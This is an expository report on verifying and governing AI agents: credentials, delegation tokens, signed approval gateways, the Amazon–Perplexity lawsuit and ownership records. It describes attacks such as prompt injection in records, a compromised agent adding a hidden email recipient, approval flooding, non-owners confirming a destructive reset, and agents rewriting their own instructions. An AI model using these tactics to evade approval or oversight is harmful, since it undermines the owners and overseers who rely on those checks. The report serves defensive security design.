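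The newer *69% Of Enterprises Deploy AI Agents With Shared Credentials* (2026) reports that 69% of organisations share credentials between agents and 32% give each agent its own identity with limited permissions. The figures appear to come from a June 2026 VentureBeat survey of 107 organisations with more than 100 employees. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. The rise from 45.6% to 69% isn't evidence of a trend, because the questions and respondents differed. Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) reports that fixed keys, passwords and shared service accounts are the most common authentication methods for agents, and that only 18% of respondents were highly confident in their ability to manage agent identities. Sharing is clearly common, but the utility would learn more from a list of which of its own agents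 share a key than from a better national percentage.

Giving each agent a separate key doesn't help once someone steals one, because a thief with a copy of a simple key looks exactly like the agent. A certificate is safer because a copy is useless without the private key, and a short lifetime limits the damage if the thief gets both. But a thief who controls the machine can get new certificates by running a process with the registered properties.

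People can also copy the agent itself. Companies often do this to handle more work, and the copies may all present the same credential. Copying becomes an attack when others count each copy as a separate participant, for example in a system where agents rate suppliers. Otsuka and colleagues suggest tying the credential to a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that can prove which code it is running. This makes copying more expensive, but someone can still reproduce the setup on other machines.

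An agent's model or instructions can change while its name stays the same. Hashes catch edited instructions but not prompt injection, which changes what the agent does without changing the stored text. Ramil and colleagues propose adding a behavioural fingerprint, a record of how the agent performs over time, to reveal a swapped model. But an agent's behaviour already varies between runs, so a fingerprint with enough tolerance to avoid false alarms would miss small changes.

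Tools have a similar weakness. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, does not require a check that ties a tool to its provider. In *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols*, Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues (2026) measured how often a tool from the wrong provider ran when agents were connected to several tool servers at once.

The hardest case is one party running many identities, called a Sybil attack. Each identity is valid, so every check succeeds. If a website allows 100 requests an hour from each key address, someone with 50 addresses can send 5,000. Meunier and Major acknowledge that their protocol doesn't prevent this, since they designed it for honest agents that want sites to recognise them. A defender has to make identities hard to replace, for instance by dealing only with companies under contract, or by requiring a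 deposit that the owner loses if the agent misbehaves.

### Agent Trust Infrastructure

Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, combined several of these checks into one design for agents that work across organisations, and measured how many attacks it stopped. Each organisation runs its own certificate authority, a service that signs certificates for its agents. Two organisations that want to work together exchange their authorities' public keys, and no central body stands above them. Software outside the language model then applies five layers, which Nguyen and Husain call planes:

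- Identity checks that the sender signed the request with its own key. The agent's identifier is a hash of the public key, so nobody can pick one freely.
- Trust checks that a recognised authority issued the certificate to an agent of its own organisation, that the certificate has not expired and that nobody has revoked it.
- Attestation compares the agent's model, tools and instructions with the approved versions.
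- Policy checks every database read and write against fixed rules. For example, one organisation may read another's records but may not change them.
- Accountability keeps a signed log in which each entry contains a hash of the previous one, so that editing an entry breaks the chain.

The security tests used two simulated organisations with university-style offices, such as a registrar and a financial aid office. Five small, older language models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, served as the agents. Nguyen and Husain added the checks one layer at a time and ran most of the 14 attacks 75 times at each stage, in five wordings. A panel of five models voted on whether each attack had been stopped, and four of the five were also being tested.

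| Attack | Stopped with no checks | Stopped with all blocking checks |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider with no key asks for a student's grades | 20% | 100% |
| An impostor presents a certificate from an unrecognised authority | 53% | 100% |
| Someone replaces the agent's model | 0% | 100% |
| Someone resubmits a transfer that the office has already processed | 15% | 75% |
| One organisation tells another to change its own records | 15% | 71% |
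| Advising notes contain a hidden instruction (prompt injection) | 51% | 52% |
| A single request combines private data from two offices | 31% | 32% |

Across all 14 attacks, the average share stopped rose from 43% to 84%, though some of the underlying numbers were inferred from how the checks work. For the 11 attacks that Nguyen and Husain measured at every stage, it rose from 40% to 80%. Ordinary tasks succeeded 91% of the time without the checks and 92% with them, and the checks took about 174 microseconds per request.

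The 84% depends heavily on which attacks were in the set. Eight of the 14 targeted something that identity, trust or attestation checks cover directly, and all eight reached 100%. The same design would have averaged lower on a set with more prompt injection. Software that compares the running model with the approved one can also easily detect a replaced model. The 0% without checks is more informative, because the substitute model did its job normally and nothing else in the system detected the change.

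The released software lets the receiving organisation check what the *calling* agent is running. This is the design's most original feature, and Nguyen and Husain did not find it in the other open-source tools they examined, but their experiments did not test it. The experiments used a simpler check on the agent that first received each request, and ran all the organisations inside one program. The full version would rely on a report from the caller's own computer, which an intruder who controls that computer can falsify. For an agent that uses a rented model, as the utility's does, even an unfalsified report could show only which model the utility had requested.

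### What is verification worth if a verified agent can still misbehave?

A valid credential does not make an agent safe. Otsuka and colleagues argue that an agent can pass every check and exceed its mandate a moment later because someone has injected instructions or the model has made a mistake. The ATI results support this argument, since all the checks together changed the rate of prompt injection by one percentage point, well within the experiment's noise.

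A defender still needs a reliable name to limit an agent or cut it off, and the same experiments support this. When the receiving side could revoke a compromised partner organisation, the share of that partner's attacks that were stopped rose from 37% to 93%. With identity, trust and attestation checks already on, adding the rule against changing another organisation's records raised the share from 16% to 71%. Applying that rule in software requires knowing where a request started.

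How useful this is depends partly on how quickly an agent's credentials stop working. If the utility's administrators delete the billing agent's registration, its last certificate could keep working for up to an hour under SPIRE's older default, long enough for about 42 requests at 1,000 a day. Signed web requests take longer to cut off. Meunier and Major define no way to revoke a key, so the owner can only remove it from the published list and wait for each site to fetch the list again. Their example lets sites keep a copy for a day, long enough for another 1,000 requests.

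How useful it is to verify an agent's identity also depends on whether its owner can start again under another name. The payment processor can cut off the utility's agent and expect the ban to last, because the utility cannot easily become a different company. If a website blocks a stranger's key address, the same agent may return from a new one within minutes. Verification is therefore much more useful between business partners than on the open web.

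Strict verification also has drawbacks. Otsuka and colleagues warn that when a company blocks every agent without approved credentials, employees may move their agents to channels that nobody monitors. Small organisations without identity specialists may be shut out even when their agents are harmless. Otsuka and colleagues also worry about the computing power that universal checking would need. This worry seems overstated for ordinary signatures, which take 174 millionths of a second per request, but that figure doesn't apply to more elaborate proofs.

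Agents should have credentials, even though the objection is correct about what a credential proves. The utility should first give each agent a separate key, so that it can shut down one without stopping another. It could then record the requested model's name and a hash of the instructions with every refund, which takes little work and would let an investigator see whether someone had changed either. The processor's $200 limit on refunds should stay in place whatever the credentials prove.

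## Whom does an agent represent when it acts?

Suppose Anywhere Gas and Electric deploys a billing agent, and a customer's adult son writes to it asking for a refund on his mother's account. Looking up the account requires the mother's permission, and paying the refund requires the utility's authority over its own money, so the son has supplied none of the authority his request needs.

A principal is a person or organisation on whose authority an agent may act. The mother and the utility are both principals here, and the son can speak for his mother only if she has agreed. A defender therefore needs to know who asked for each action, who deployed the agent and whose authority the agent used.

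Software often doesn't record these facts separately. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, a draft submitted to the IETF, McGuinness (2026) finds that current standards lack a consistent way to record who is acting for whom. McGuinness proposes separate fields for the registered software, the principal who gives the authority and the actor that uses it. Even those fields would not identify the son if he had signed in with his mother's password.

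### Delegation and impersonation

An agent can use another party's authority, such as a customer's, by delegation or by impersonation. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the receiving system can tell that it is acting for the customer. If the agent impersonates the customer, the receiving system cannot tell the two apart. The distinction comes from *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), an IETF standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues.

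OAuth is a widely used set of standards that lets a person give a program limited access to an account without handing over the password. The program gets a token from an authorisation server instead. Token exchange lets a program trade one token for another that suits the next service it has to call. For the billing agent, it could work like this:

1. A customer signs in, and the utility's authorisation server issues a token about her. The token can include a "may act" field that names the billing agent as allowed to act for her.
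2. The billing agent sends the server this token as the *subject token*, which identifies the party it wants to act for. It sends its own token as the *actor token*, which identifies the party that will do the acting. It also names the billing database as the service it wants to call, and asks for permission to read bills.
3. The server validates both tokens and checks whether its policy and the "may act" field allow the arrangement.
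4. If they do, the server issues a new token with the customer as its subject and the billing agent as its actor.
5. The agent presents the new token to the database, which returns the customer's bills and nobody else's.

If the agent leaves out the actor token, the server can issue only an impersonation token. The two kinds of token differ in a single field:

| Field | What it records | Delegation | Impersonation |
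|---|---|---|---|
| Subject (`sub`) | Whose rights the token conveys | The customer | The customer |
| Actor (`act`) | Who is using those rights | The billing agent | Absent |
| Audience (`aud`) | Where the token works | The billing database | The billing database |
| Scope (`scope`) | What the token allows | Reading bills | Reading bills |
| Expiry (`exp`) | When the token stops working | In one hour | In one hour |

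The server can limit a token to a single task or a single minute whether or not it has an actor field, so impersonation does not necessarily give an agent broader access. But without that field, the database cannot apply a stricter rule to agents than to people, and its log will attribute the agent's lookup of the customer's bills to the customer. Impersonation mainly suits older systems that cannot read an actor field.

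Agents also pass work to other agents. If the billing agent hands the customer's case to a refund agent, the refund agent can exchange the token again. The new token still has the customer as its subject, but its actor field now names the refund agent and contains a second actor field naming the billing agent. Longer chains nest the same way, with the earliest actor in the innermost field.

These earlier actors are "informational only". A service that receives the token must base its access decision only on the token's main fields and the current actor. If the utility learns that someone has compromised the billing agent, the refund system therefore cannot reject the token based on the nested field. The authorisation server has to refuse the exchange that would produce the token.

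Cancelling the customer's original token may not help either. Jones and colleagues treat each exchange as a one-time event that creates no close link between the old token and the new one. A server can pass a cancellation on to the new token, but the standard does not require it to. The utility would have to add something like Sharma and Shah's procedure, which also cancels derived grants.

Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) also point out, in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, that the standard allows nested actors but has no common rules for preserving or validating the chain across several exchanges. Until companies agree on rules, a defender should treat a chain that has passed through other companies as a lead for investigators, and base access decisions on the current actor and the scope.

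### Each handover may only narrow authority

Write S(k) for the set of actions that the party at step k may take on the principal's behalf, where step 0 is the principal. The rule for a safe handover is:

S(k+1) ⊆ S(k)

The rule is that nobody can pass on authority they do not have. Jones and colleagues suggest but do not require limiting a token's scope to reduce abuse, so whoever runs the authorisation server has to enforce the rule.

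At a hypothetical company, the sales director may spend $50,000 on travel, but company policy limits agents to $10,000. She asks an agent to book one trip and grants it $2,000. The agent must stay within all three limits, so it may spend at most $2,000, the smallest of them. It then asks a helper agent to gather quotes. This requires no money, so the helper may search fares but not spend anything.

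If the agent impersonated the director, the travel site could not detect that an agent was buying, so it could not apply the $10,000 policy. It would allow up to $50,000 unless the token carried a lower limit.

If the only suitable fare costs $2,300, more than the agent is allowed to spend, it can ask the director, who can approve up to $10,000 on her own. This does not break the rule, because the new authority comes from her. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) builds such limits into a system called AgentBound, which checks the delegated permission, the owner's signed rules and the website's description of what an action does. AgentBound applies the strictest of the three, and no later approval can allow an action that the delegated permission forbids.

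The subset rule does not limit total spending, because it compares permissions one at a time. If the booking agent gives two helpers $2,000 each, both grants satisfy the rule, yet together they allow $4,000 of spending. If the $2,000 limit applied to each purchase, the agent could also make five bookings of $1,900. A budget therefore needs a shared running total, kept by software that the agents cannot change.

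Narrowing the helper's authority also does not limit its influence on the booking agent. The helper cannot spend a dollar, but if it reports a false price or leaves out the cheapest airline, the booking agent may spend its own $2,000 badly.

### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy named this kind of problem in a 1988 paper, *The Confused Deputy*. His example was a compiler on a machine that many customers shared. Users could tell the compiler which file to write its debugging output to. The compiler also had permission to write to files in a system directory, because it recorded usage statistics there, and the same directory held the company's billing records. When a user named the billing file as the place for his debugging output, the operating system let the compiler overwrite the bills because the compiler had permission to write there.

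The user had no right to write to that file, and nobody had broken into anything. The compiler held authority from two sources, the user and the operators, and had no way to indicate which one it was using for a particular write. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a single object that identifies a file and carries the right to use it. A user can give the compiler only capabilities he holds, so he cannot direct it to write to the billing records.

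The billing agent's single key to every account puts it in the compiler's position. Token exchange moves it towards Hardy's remedy, since a token with the customer as its subject gives access only to her account, whatever she asks the model to look up. This works only if the utility takes away the master key, so that the agent can't fall back on it, and ordinary code picks the token from the signed-in session. If the model chose the token, a message could lead it to choose another customer's.

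Like any valid credential, even the right token does not show that an action matches the customer's wishes. If it covers both refunds and account closures, a hidden instruction can get her account closed when she wanted a refund. Kaul and colleagues state the condition for this kind of failure formally. An action *a* is a successful attack when

R(*a*) = Valid and *a* ∉ I

where R is the website's check of the agent's permission and I is the set of actions that the owner intends. One of their examples is a refund below the agent's permitted limit that a manager should still have reviewed.

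Nobody can write down all of I. AgentBound can reliably enforce rules that the owner has signed in advance, such as requiring a manager's review or blocking refunds during certain periods, but it cannot enforce a preference that the owner never wrote down. Kaul and colleagues also place prompt injection itself outside AgentBound's scope.

### Recording what the principal agreed to

One response is to record the principal's wishes in more detail. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, a 2025 paper by Tobin South and colleagues, proposes three linked tokens. One identifies the user and another describes the agent. The third, a delegation token, connects the two and states what the agent may do and until when. A service can then check that a real person authorised this particular agent. South and colleagues also suggest that users could describe limits in ordinary language, which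 software would translate into precise rules, although someone would still have to check the translation.

Payment mandates, which are signed records of what a buyer has authorised, apply the same idea to purchases. In the first version of Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), published in September 2025, a buyer who was present for the purchase signed a *cart mandate* for particular items at a particular price, while a buyer who would be away signed an *intent mandate* in advance, with conditions such as a maximum price.

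The cart mandate is much stronger evidence of what the buyer wanted. If the sales director signs for a particular $1,840 flight, a merchant or bank can compare the purchase with what she signed. Signing for any return flight to Denver under $2,000 lets her be away when the agent buys. But she then accepts any itinerary that meets those conditions, including one with a night in an airport.

Asking the principal just before each important action avoids that trade-off, if she can trust the question. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, October 2026) sets two conditions for an approval to protect anything. Someone who compromises the agent must be unable to produce the approval, and the approval must cover exactly the action that follows. The second condition comes partly from European payment rules, which require a payer's authentication code to be tied to the amount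 and the recipient, and to become invalid if either changes.

Many approval steps fail one of these conditions. If an agent asks for a "yes" in its own chat, anyone who can write in that chat can answer. Kodathala and colleagues cite a red-team test in which an agent asked for confirmation before a destructive reset, and both confirmations came from the requester, who was not the owner. If the agent writes the description that the approver reads, the action may differ from what the approver agreed to.

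Their own design puts a gateway between the agent and the outside world, on a separate computer:

1. The gateway receives the agent's proposed action and converts it to a standard form.
2. It writes the approval card from that form. The agent can add an explanation, but only in a box marked as untrusted.
3. The user reads the card on her phone, and a key stored there signs a hash of the action.
4. The gateway carries out only the action that it stored, once.

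In one test, a user asked the agent to e-mail a report to their boss, and the compromised agent added a hidden recipient. Fifteen language models acting as approvers all approved the action when they read the agent's description, but all refused it when they read the gateway's card. Across the wider set of attacks, the card raised the share these models caught from 30% to 98%. They also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test materials. In more than 27,000 scripted trials, the design stopped attempts to change an action after approval or to reuse an approval. Approvals that did not specify the action allowed both kinds of attempt every time.

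The phone had no measurable benefit over a card that trusted software displayed on the agent's own computer, although it should help if an intruder controls that computer. When the agent flooded a simulated human approver with requests, it got a harmful one approved 45% to 60% of the time. An approval step also cannot stop actions that policy allows without approval.

None of the approvers were people, so the results do not show how often a tired employee would read the card. They do support writing the card from the action itself, since this is a property of the software. The practice is not yet common. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten systems for running agents and found none that produced an approval record an outsider could verify. In four of the eight systems where they could test it, the action could change after approval.

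### Must a user's agent identify itself to a website?

All of these designs assume that the receiving service knows an agent is involved. A lawsuit between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity is about an agent that did not identify itself. The agent, called the Assistant, is an optional feature of Perplexity's web browser, Comet. When a shopper asks it to find something on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the page in the shopper's browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on how to navigate the site. Perplexity chose not to send a label showing that the agent was active. The label would have let Amazon block the agent. This resembles impersonation in token exchange, because the requests come from the shopper's own browser and account.

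Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, accusing it of computer fraud for failing to disclose when its Comet browser was shopping for someone and for refusing to stop, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026). A federal judge in California granted a temporary ban in March 2026. Civil liberties and internet groups supported Perplexity on appeal in the ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) and the EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026).

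The appeals court lifted the ban on 4 August. Smith (2026) wrote for the court in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* that the anti-hacking law punishes a person or company that "accesses" a computer without permission. On the evidence before the court, the shopper was accessing Amazon, using the Assistant as a tool. Perplexity's servers received screenshots and sent back instructions but did not communicate directly with Amazon's servers. Smith added that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary shoppers to criminal liability for helping Perplexity.

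This ruling concerns only one word in the federal law and its California counterpart. Smith expressly left open other claims, including those about who is responsible when an agent causes harm. The court did not decide that agents have a right to conceal themselves, and Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that Amazon failed in another attempt to block Perplexity on 10 September. Later that month, Amazon filed an amended complaint. According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), the complaint relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. In the latest ruling, reported on 1 December in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026), the judge cut some of the amended claims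 but allowed those about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed. For now, an agent that hides from a US website probably doesn't break the anti-hacking law if it works as Comet did on the evidence before the appeals court, but it may still break the website's terms.

In arguing for disclosure, Amazon says that companies offering to buy from other businesses on a customer's behalf should "operate openly" and respect a business's decision not to take part. It compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which restaurants can decline to join. Security is another reason for disclosure, since a shop that knows an agent is buying can set a lower spending limit, ask the customer to confirm an unusual order and keep a more accurate log.

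But a shop can also use the same label to exclude competitors. Amazon has its own AI agents, and it sells advertising that agents do not look at. In The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*, Perplexity calls the lawsuit an attempt to block Comet for that reason. Much of the dispute is about whether a website may turn an agent away once it knows the agent is there. If websites had to treat agents and people alike unless they could point to a specific risk, agents' makers would have much less reason to hide them.

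Agents may not be able to hide from websites for long. In September Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant. According to Constantin, Amazon complained that Muse does not identify itself while browsing, yet shoppers who sent Muse to the site got a message refusing access to an "unauthorized AI agent".

### The privacy case against constant disclosure

A full record of delegation can reveal private information. If the sales director's agent sent its whole delegation chain to every travel site, each site could learn her name, her employer, which agents the company uses and that she is planning a trip. A permanent agent identifier would let websites that share data link her visits even when she never signs in. Someone who uses an agent because she cannot see a screen would in effect disclose her disability on every page. The risk is greatest when an agent is reading pages, because a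 person doing so without an agent would often have been anonymous.

An agent can disclose its presence without disclosing its user. Jones and colleagues advise putting only the minimum necessary data in a token and allow the subject to be anonymous or a pseudonym. Prasad and colleagues define versions of the actor chain that reveal all the actors, some of them or only the current one. A provider using the signed web requests that Meunier and Major propose could sign all its customers' browsing with one key, so that a site learns which company provides the agent but not which customer is using it. The provider would still need to log each agent separately, or nobody could trace a harmful action later.

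Labelling an agent also reveals little about the identity of a customer who has signed in, because the shop already knows who she is. The shop could still use the label to show agents higher prices or turn them away, but rules on how websites treat agents are a better response to that risk than secrecy.

Hiding from websites also does not protect users from the agent's provider. In CNA's *Perplexity AI's Comet browser snoops on users who shut off tracking feature*, two users allege that Comet kept collecting the addresses of the sites they visited after they turned collection off. They had used Comet to research medical conditions and, in one case, legal strategy for a child custody dispute. No court has ruled on these claims. If true, they are a reason to limit what providers collect, but not to tell websites more.

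Disclosure should therefore depend on what the agent is doing. An agent that only reads public pages need not reveal whom it works for. One that spends money, changes a record or opens a private account should disclose that it is an agent and show its authority for that action. The rest of the chain can stay in the agent owner's logs. For example, when the billing agent requests a refund, the payment processor needs to know that the utility's agent is asking, which payment to reverse and a reference number for the customer's request, but it does not need her bank statement.

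## Who owns an agent, and who answers for it?

When the billing agent at Anywhere Gas and Electric issues a wrong refund, someone has to stop the agent, someone has to decide whether it should run again, and someone has to bear the loss. These may be different parties, and people call each of them the agent's owner.

"Ownership" of an agent has at least four meanings. Legal title is ownership of the software as property. Administrative control is the power to change the agent's settings or switch it off. Business responsibility means deciding what the agent is for and whether the company still needs it. Liability means a court can order a party to pay for harm.

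Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, ran agents on a set-up that separates the four. Each agent used OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to tools, memory and messaging, on its own machine at the cloud company Fly.io. Some of the agents called Claude Opus, a model made by Anthropic. If the utility's complaints team built its agent the same way, ownership would divide like this:

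| Meaning | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Legal title | OpenClaw's authors for the framework, Anthropic for the model, and the utility for little more than the instructions it wrote |
| Administrative control | The engineer with the login; Fly.io and Anthropic can also cut off the machine or the model |
| Business responsibility | The head of complaints |
| Liability for harm | Probably the utility, perhaps with a supplier |

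Legal title matters least to a defender. The utility can stop the agent without owning any of OpenClaw's code, while OpenClaw's developers cannot stop it. Administrative control is also less clear than the table suggests. The agents in the experiment could rewrite their own operating instructions, so the engineer did not have sole control over those instructions.

### Two definitions and one product

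Shapira and colleagues define the owner as the human who first configures the agent, controls the environment it runs in and can change or revoke its permissions. For the complaints agent, that is the engineer. *Owner-Harm* (Zhang and Jiang, 2026) defines the owner as the entity that deploys the agent, grants it access to resources and is accountable for its actions. Under this definition, the owner is the utility.

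Each definition suits its purpose. Shapira and colleagues studied whose instructions agents follow, so they needed a particular person. Zhang and Jiang studied agents that harm the organisations deploying them, so they needed a party with something to lose. In their notation, an agent harms its owner when one of its actions helps to cause a change from state *s₀* to state *s′* and

U(*s′*) < U(*s₀*)

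where U measures how good a state is for the owner.

Both definitions are hard to apply when circumstances change. If the engineer hands her login to a colleague, the person who first configured the agent no longer controls it. If an employee deploys an agent without telling anyone, he has granted the access, but outsiders will expect the company to answer for it. A defender should therefore record both the organisation that answers to outsiders and the people inside it who can act.

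Microsoft Entra Agent ID, a product for managing agents' identities, separates administrative control from business responsibility. Microsoft describes three roles:

| Role | Job | Who can hold it | Required? | Power over the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Technical administration | Individual users or other software, but not groups | No | Change settings and credentials; disable, re-enable, delete or restore |
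| Sponsor | Business purpose and continued need | Users and some kinds of group | Yes, at least one at creation | Request access, change sponsors, disable, or delete reversibly |
| Manager | The agent's place in the company hierarchy | Individual users | No | Request access for the agent's user account |

In Entra, an agent's "owner" can be another program, and the sponsor answers for the agent. A company that copies the owner field into its own register may therefore record the wrong party.

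The sponsor rule is sensible, but a company can satisfy it without anyone deciding who the sponsor should be. If a user creates an agent through an application and names no sponsor, the software normally records that user as the sponsor. Microsoft elsewhere describes the sponsor as an accountable human, yet the product also accepts groups, and every member of a group gets the sponsor's rights. One agent can have up to 100 sponsors, so an investigator may not know which of them to contact.

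### The ownership record and its life cycle

The ownership record needs six fields. Most of them exist so that a stranger can act on the record during an incident.

| Field | Entry for the billing agent | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Accountable person | The head of billing | Nobody decides whether the agent should keep running |
| Deputy | The head of customer accounts | Decisions wait until the accountable person returns from holiday |
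| Purpose | Answer billing questions and request refunds of up to $200 | Reviewers cannot tell which permissions are excessive |
| Permissions | Read the signed-in customer's account, request refunds, save notes | Reviewers do not know what there is to remove |
| Review date | 1 March 2027 | Permissions granted for testing stay in place |
| Shutdown contact | The 24-hour operations desk | The agent keeps running while staff look for someone with a login |

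The ownership record lists the accountable person and the shutdown contact in separate fields because the accountable person, such as the head of billing, may not have the technical access to shut the agent down. The record should be stored where the agent cannot edit it. OpenClaw, by contrast, keeps its profile of the user in the agent's own workspace, where the agent can edit it.

**Creation.** The record should exist before the agent receives its first credential. Vibhuti Sinha of Saviynt, which sells identity software, says in a company blog post quoted by SC Media that one of the biggest mistakes is when a developer grants broad access for testing and nobody narrows it later. The first review should therefore take place when testing ends, even if later reviews are annual.

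A job change is easier to miss than a departure because the employee's account stays active. If the head of billing moves to marketing, every automatic check will still find a valid owner for their agents. Microsoft offers three workflow tasks for this situation: e-mailing the sponsor's manager, e-mailing the other sponsors, and transferring sponsorship to the manager. An administrator has to build the workflow and choose which tasks to include.

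Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* warns that without these workflows, a departing sponsor's agents pass to the sponsor's manager, and nobody tells the manager. The agents keep their permissions. But Microsoft's instructions for building workflows list the transfer as an optional task, so it is unclear what happens if nobody selects it. A company can find out by making a test account the sponsor of a harmless agent and then closing the account.

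The utility must also decide what the agents do until they have a new owner. A commentary in SC Media notes that shutting down everything a departing employee created may stop a critical process, while leaving unknown agents running keeps their access open. As a middle course, the utility could let the billing agent keep answering questions but remove its refund tool until a new owner accepts the agent.

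When an agent changes owners, the new owner should read its purpose and permissions before explicitly accepting it. Staff should then remove the old owner's access and replace any credentials that person could have copied.

Saviynt's steps for retiring an agent are to revoke its credentials and tokens, remove its permissions and connections to other systems, block further use, and keep an unalterable record of who approved the retirement and what access was removed. The record has to outlast the agent because some agents finish one task and disappear before anyone notices a problem.

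### Threats to the record

An orphaned agent is one that still runs and holds permissions although nobody answers for it, usually because of neglect. Rencore, a software company, counts how many of each agent's registered owners and sponsors have disabled accounts, which is an easy way to find possible orphans. The count misses owners who have changed jobs and contractors whose guest accounts still work. It also misses agents whose recorded owner is a manager who inherited them without being told, because the record is valid even though nobody is overseeing the agent. Asking each recorded owner to confirm the role once or twice a year would catch these cases.

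An unauthorised transfer happens when someone without the right to do so changes who is named in the record. In Entra, sponsors can change the list of sponsors and owners can add both owners and sponsors, so an intruder in either account could make an unauthorised transfer. If the sponsor is a group, whoever controls its membership can do so too. The owner role is more valuable to an intruder because sponsors cannot alter credentials or settings, though a sponsor can still request more access for the agent and give a business reason for it. Telling the previous owner and the deputy about every change is an easy protection, and a change of owner for an agent that handles money should also need a second person's approval.

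Control of an agent can be disputed even when there is no intruder. Suppose the sponsor disables the complaints agent during an incident, and the engineer who owns it in Entra thinks this is an overreaction and turns it back on. *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026) records that Microsoft corrected its documentation in September 2026 to make clear that sponsors cannot re-enable or restore an agent. Owners can, so the technical owner can reverse the business sponsor's decision. Guest users can also hold both roles, so a contractor in a dispute over fees might be the only person named on the agent.

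A company can settle most such disputes in advance by letting anyone named in the record stop the agent and requiring the accountable person's consent to restart it. This makes the agent easier to stop than to restart, which is right for an agent that handles refunds. It would be a bad rule for an agent that takes reports of gas leaks, unless staff were ready to take the calls when it stopped.

### One named owner, many users

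Manish Acharya, also of Saviynt, calls agents without a human owner the biggest threat the company currently sees. His practical reason for naming an owner in the register is that access reviews have to be sent to someone.

Amir Ofek, head of the agent-security company aizome, objects in another SC Media article that agents do not work one-to-one with people. Many employees may use the same HR agent, and what it is allowed to do for each of them depends on the user, the agent and the system it contacts. For example, an employee can see her own salary, while the head of HR can see everyone's.

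Ofek's point rules out giving the agent its owner's permissions. If the HR agent had the permissions of its owner, the head of HR, any employee could use it to look up a colleague's salary. But someone still has to decide whether the agent should be able to read salaries at all, and no single user can decide that for the others. The article ends by recommending an accountable human owner for each agent. The user's permissions should limit each request, and the owner should answer for how the company set up the agent.

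A bigger problem is that the named owner may lack the time or authority to do the job. Reviewing 300 agents for half an hour each every quarter takes 600 hours a year, about a third of a full-time job. The owner also needs the authority to refuse permissions that colleagues want. Both companies sell products for managing agents, and neither offers evidence that named owners reduce incidents. The case for naming owners is practical, because alerts and decisions have to go to somebody.

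### Binding Agent ID

All of these records are internal, so an outsider has to trust the company that keeps them. In *Binding Agent ID* (December 2025), Lin, Zhang and colleagues propose a record that outsiders could check. They contrast two models of responsibility. In the autonomous model, an agent would be liable for itself, which would require the law to treat it as a person. In the binding model, every agent has a human or organisation that answers for it. They consider only the binding model workable at present, because AI has no legal status of its own.

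Their system, BAID, works roughly as follows:

1. The owner's device scans the owner's face and stores a template of it in the agent's configuration.
2. The owner proves to be a real person or legal entity and registers on a blockchain, a shared ledger whose past entries nobody can quietly change. The owner's name stays private.
3. The owner registers the agent under an identifier built from a fingerprint of its program, a hash of its configuration, the owner's identifier and a readable name.
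4. When the agent deals with a stranger, it runs inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine. This software produces a proof that a program ran correctly without revealing its private inputs. The proof covers the face match, the configuration and each turn of the conversation, and each new proof also checks the previous one.
5. The stranger verifies the proof, along with a credential in which the owner has signed what the agent may do for this task.

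The face match compares two lists of 128 numbers, **v** from the camera and **w** from the stored template, and succeeds if

(**v** · **w**) / (‖**v**‖ ‖**w**‖) ≥ τ

where τ is a threshold set in advance. Lin and colleagues measured the cost of the proofs on an Apple M1 computer:

| Step | Time to produce the proof | Time to check it | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face match | 15.0 s | 14 ms | 238 KB |
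| Configuration | 31.4 s | 28 ms | 488 KB |
| First turn | 40.2 s | 43 ms | 737 KB |
| Second turn | 37.7 s | 74 ms | 987 KB |
| Third turn | 38.3 s | 93 ms | 1,236 KB |

Checking the proofs is fast, but producing them for one three-turn conversation takes about two minutes and 43 seconds. If each of the billing agent's 1,000 daily requests were such a conversation, the utility would need 45 hours of computing a day on that machine. Customers would also wait around 40 seconds for each proven reply, a delay that might be tolerable for a house purchase.

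The blockchain charges for work in units called gas. Registering an owner took 390,325 units, registering an agent 507,763, updating an agent 128,837 and removing one 124,117. At one billionth of an ether per unit, registering an agent would cost about 0.0005 ether, though the price per unit changes constantly.

BAID relies on scanning the owner's face, so it fits a personal assistant better than a company's agent. Lin and colleagues' example registers a sales agent to a company's sales division rather than to a person. Changing an agent's owner is also awkward. The three life-cycle functions they describe add, update and remove agents, and an agent's identifier contains its owner's. A new owner therefore means a new identifier, and other parties would have to learn that the old and new identifiers belong to the same agent.

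The proof shows that some list of numbers matched the template, but not that the numbers came from a live camera. Lin and colleagues say the face check prevents "command injection attacks". It does stop a stranger from operating the agent directly, but it doesn't stop prompt injection. Owners can also stay anonymous on the ledger, so a person the agent harmed would still need someone to reveal the owner's name before making a claim.

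### Who pays for the harm?

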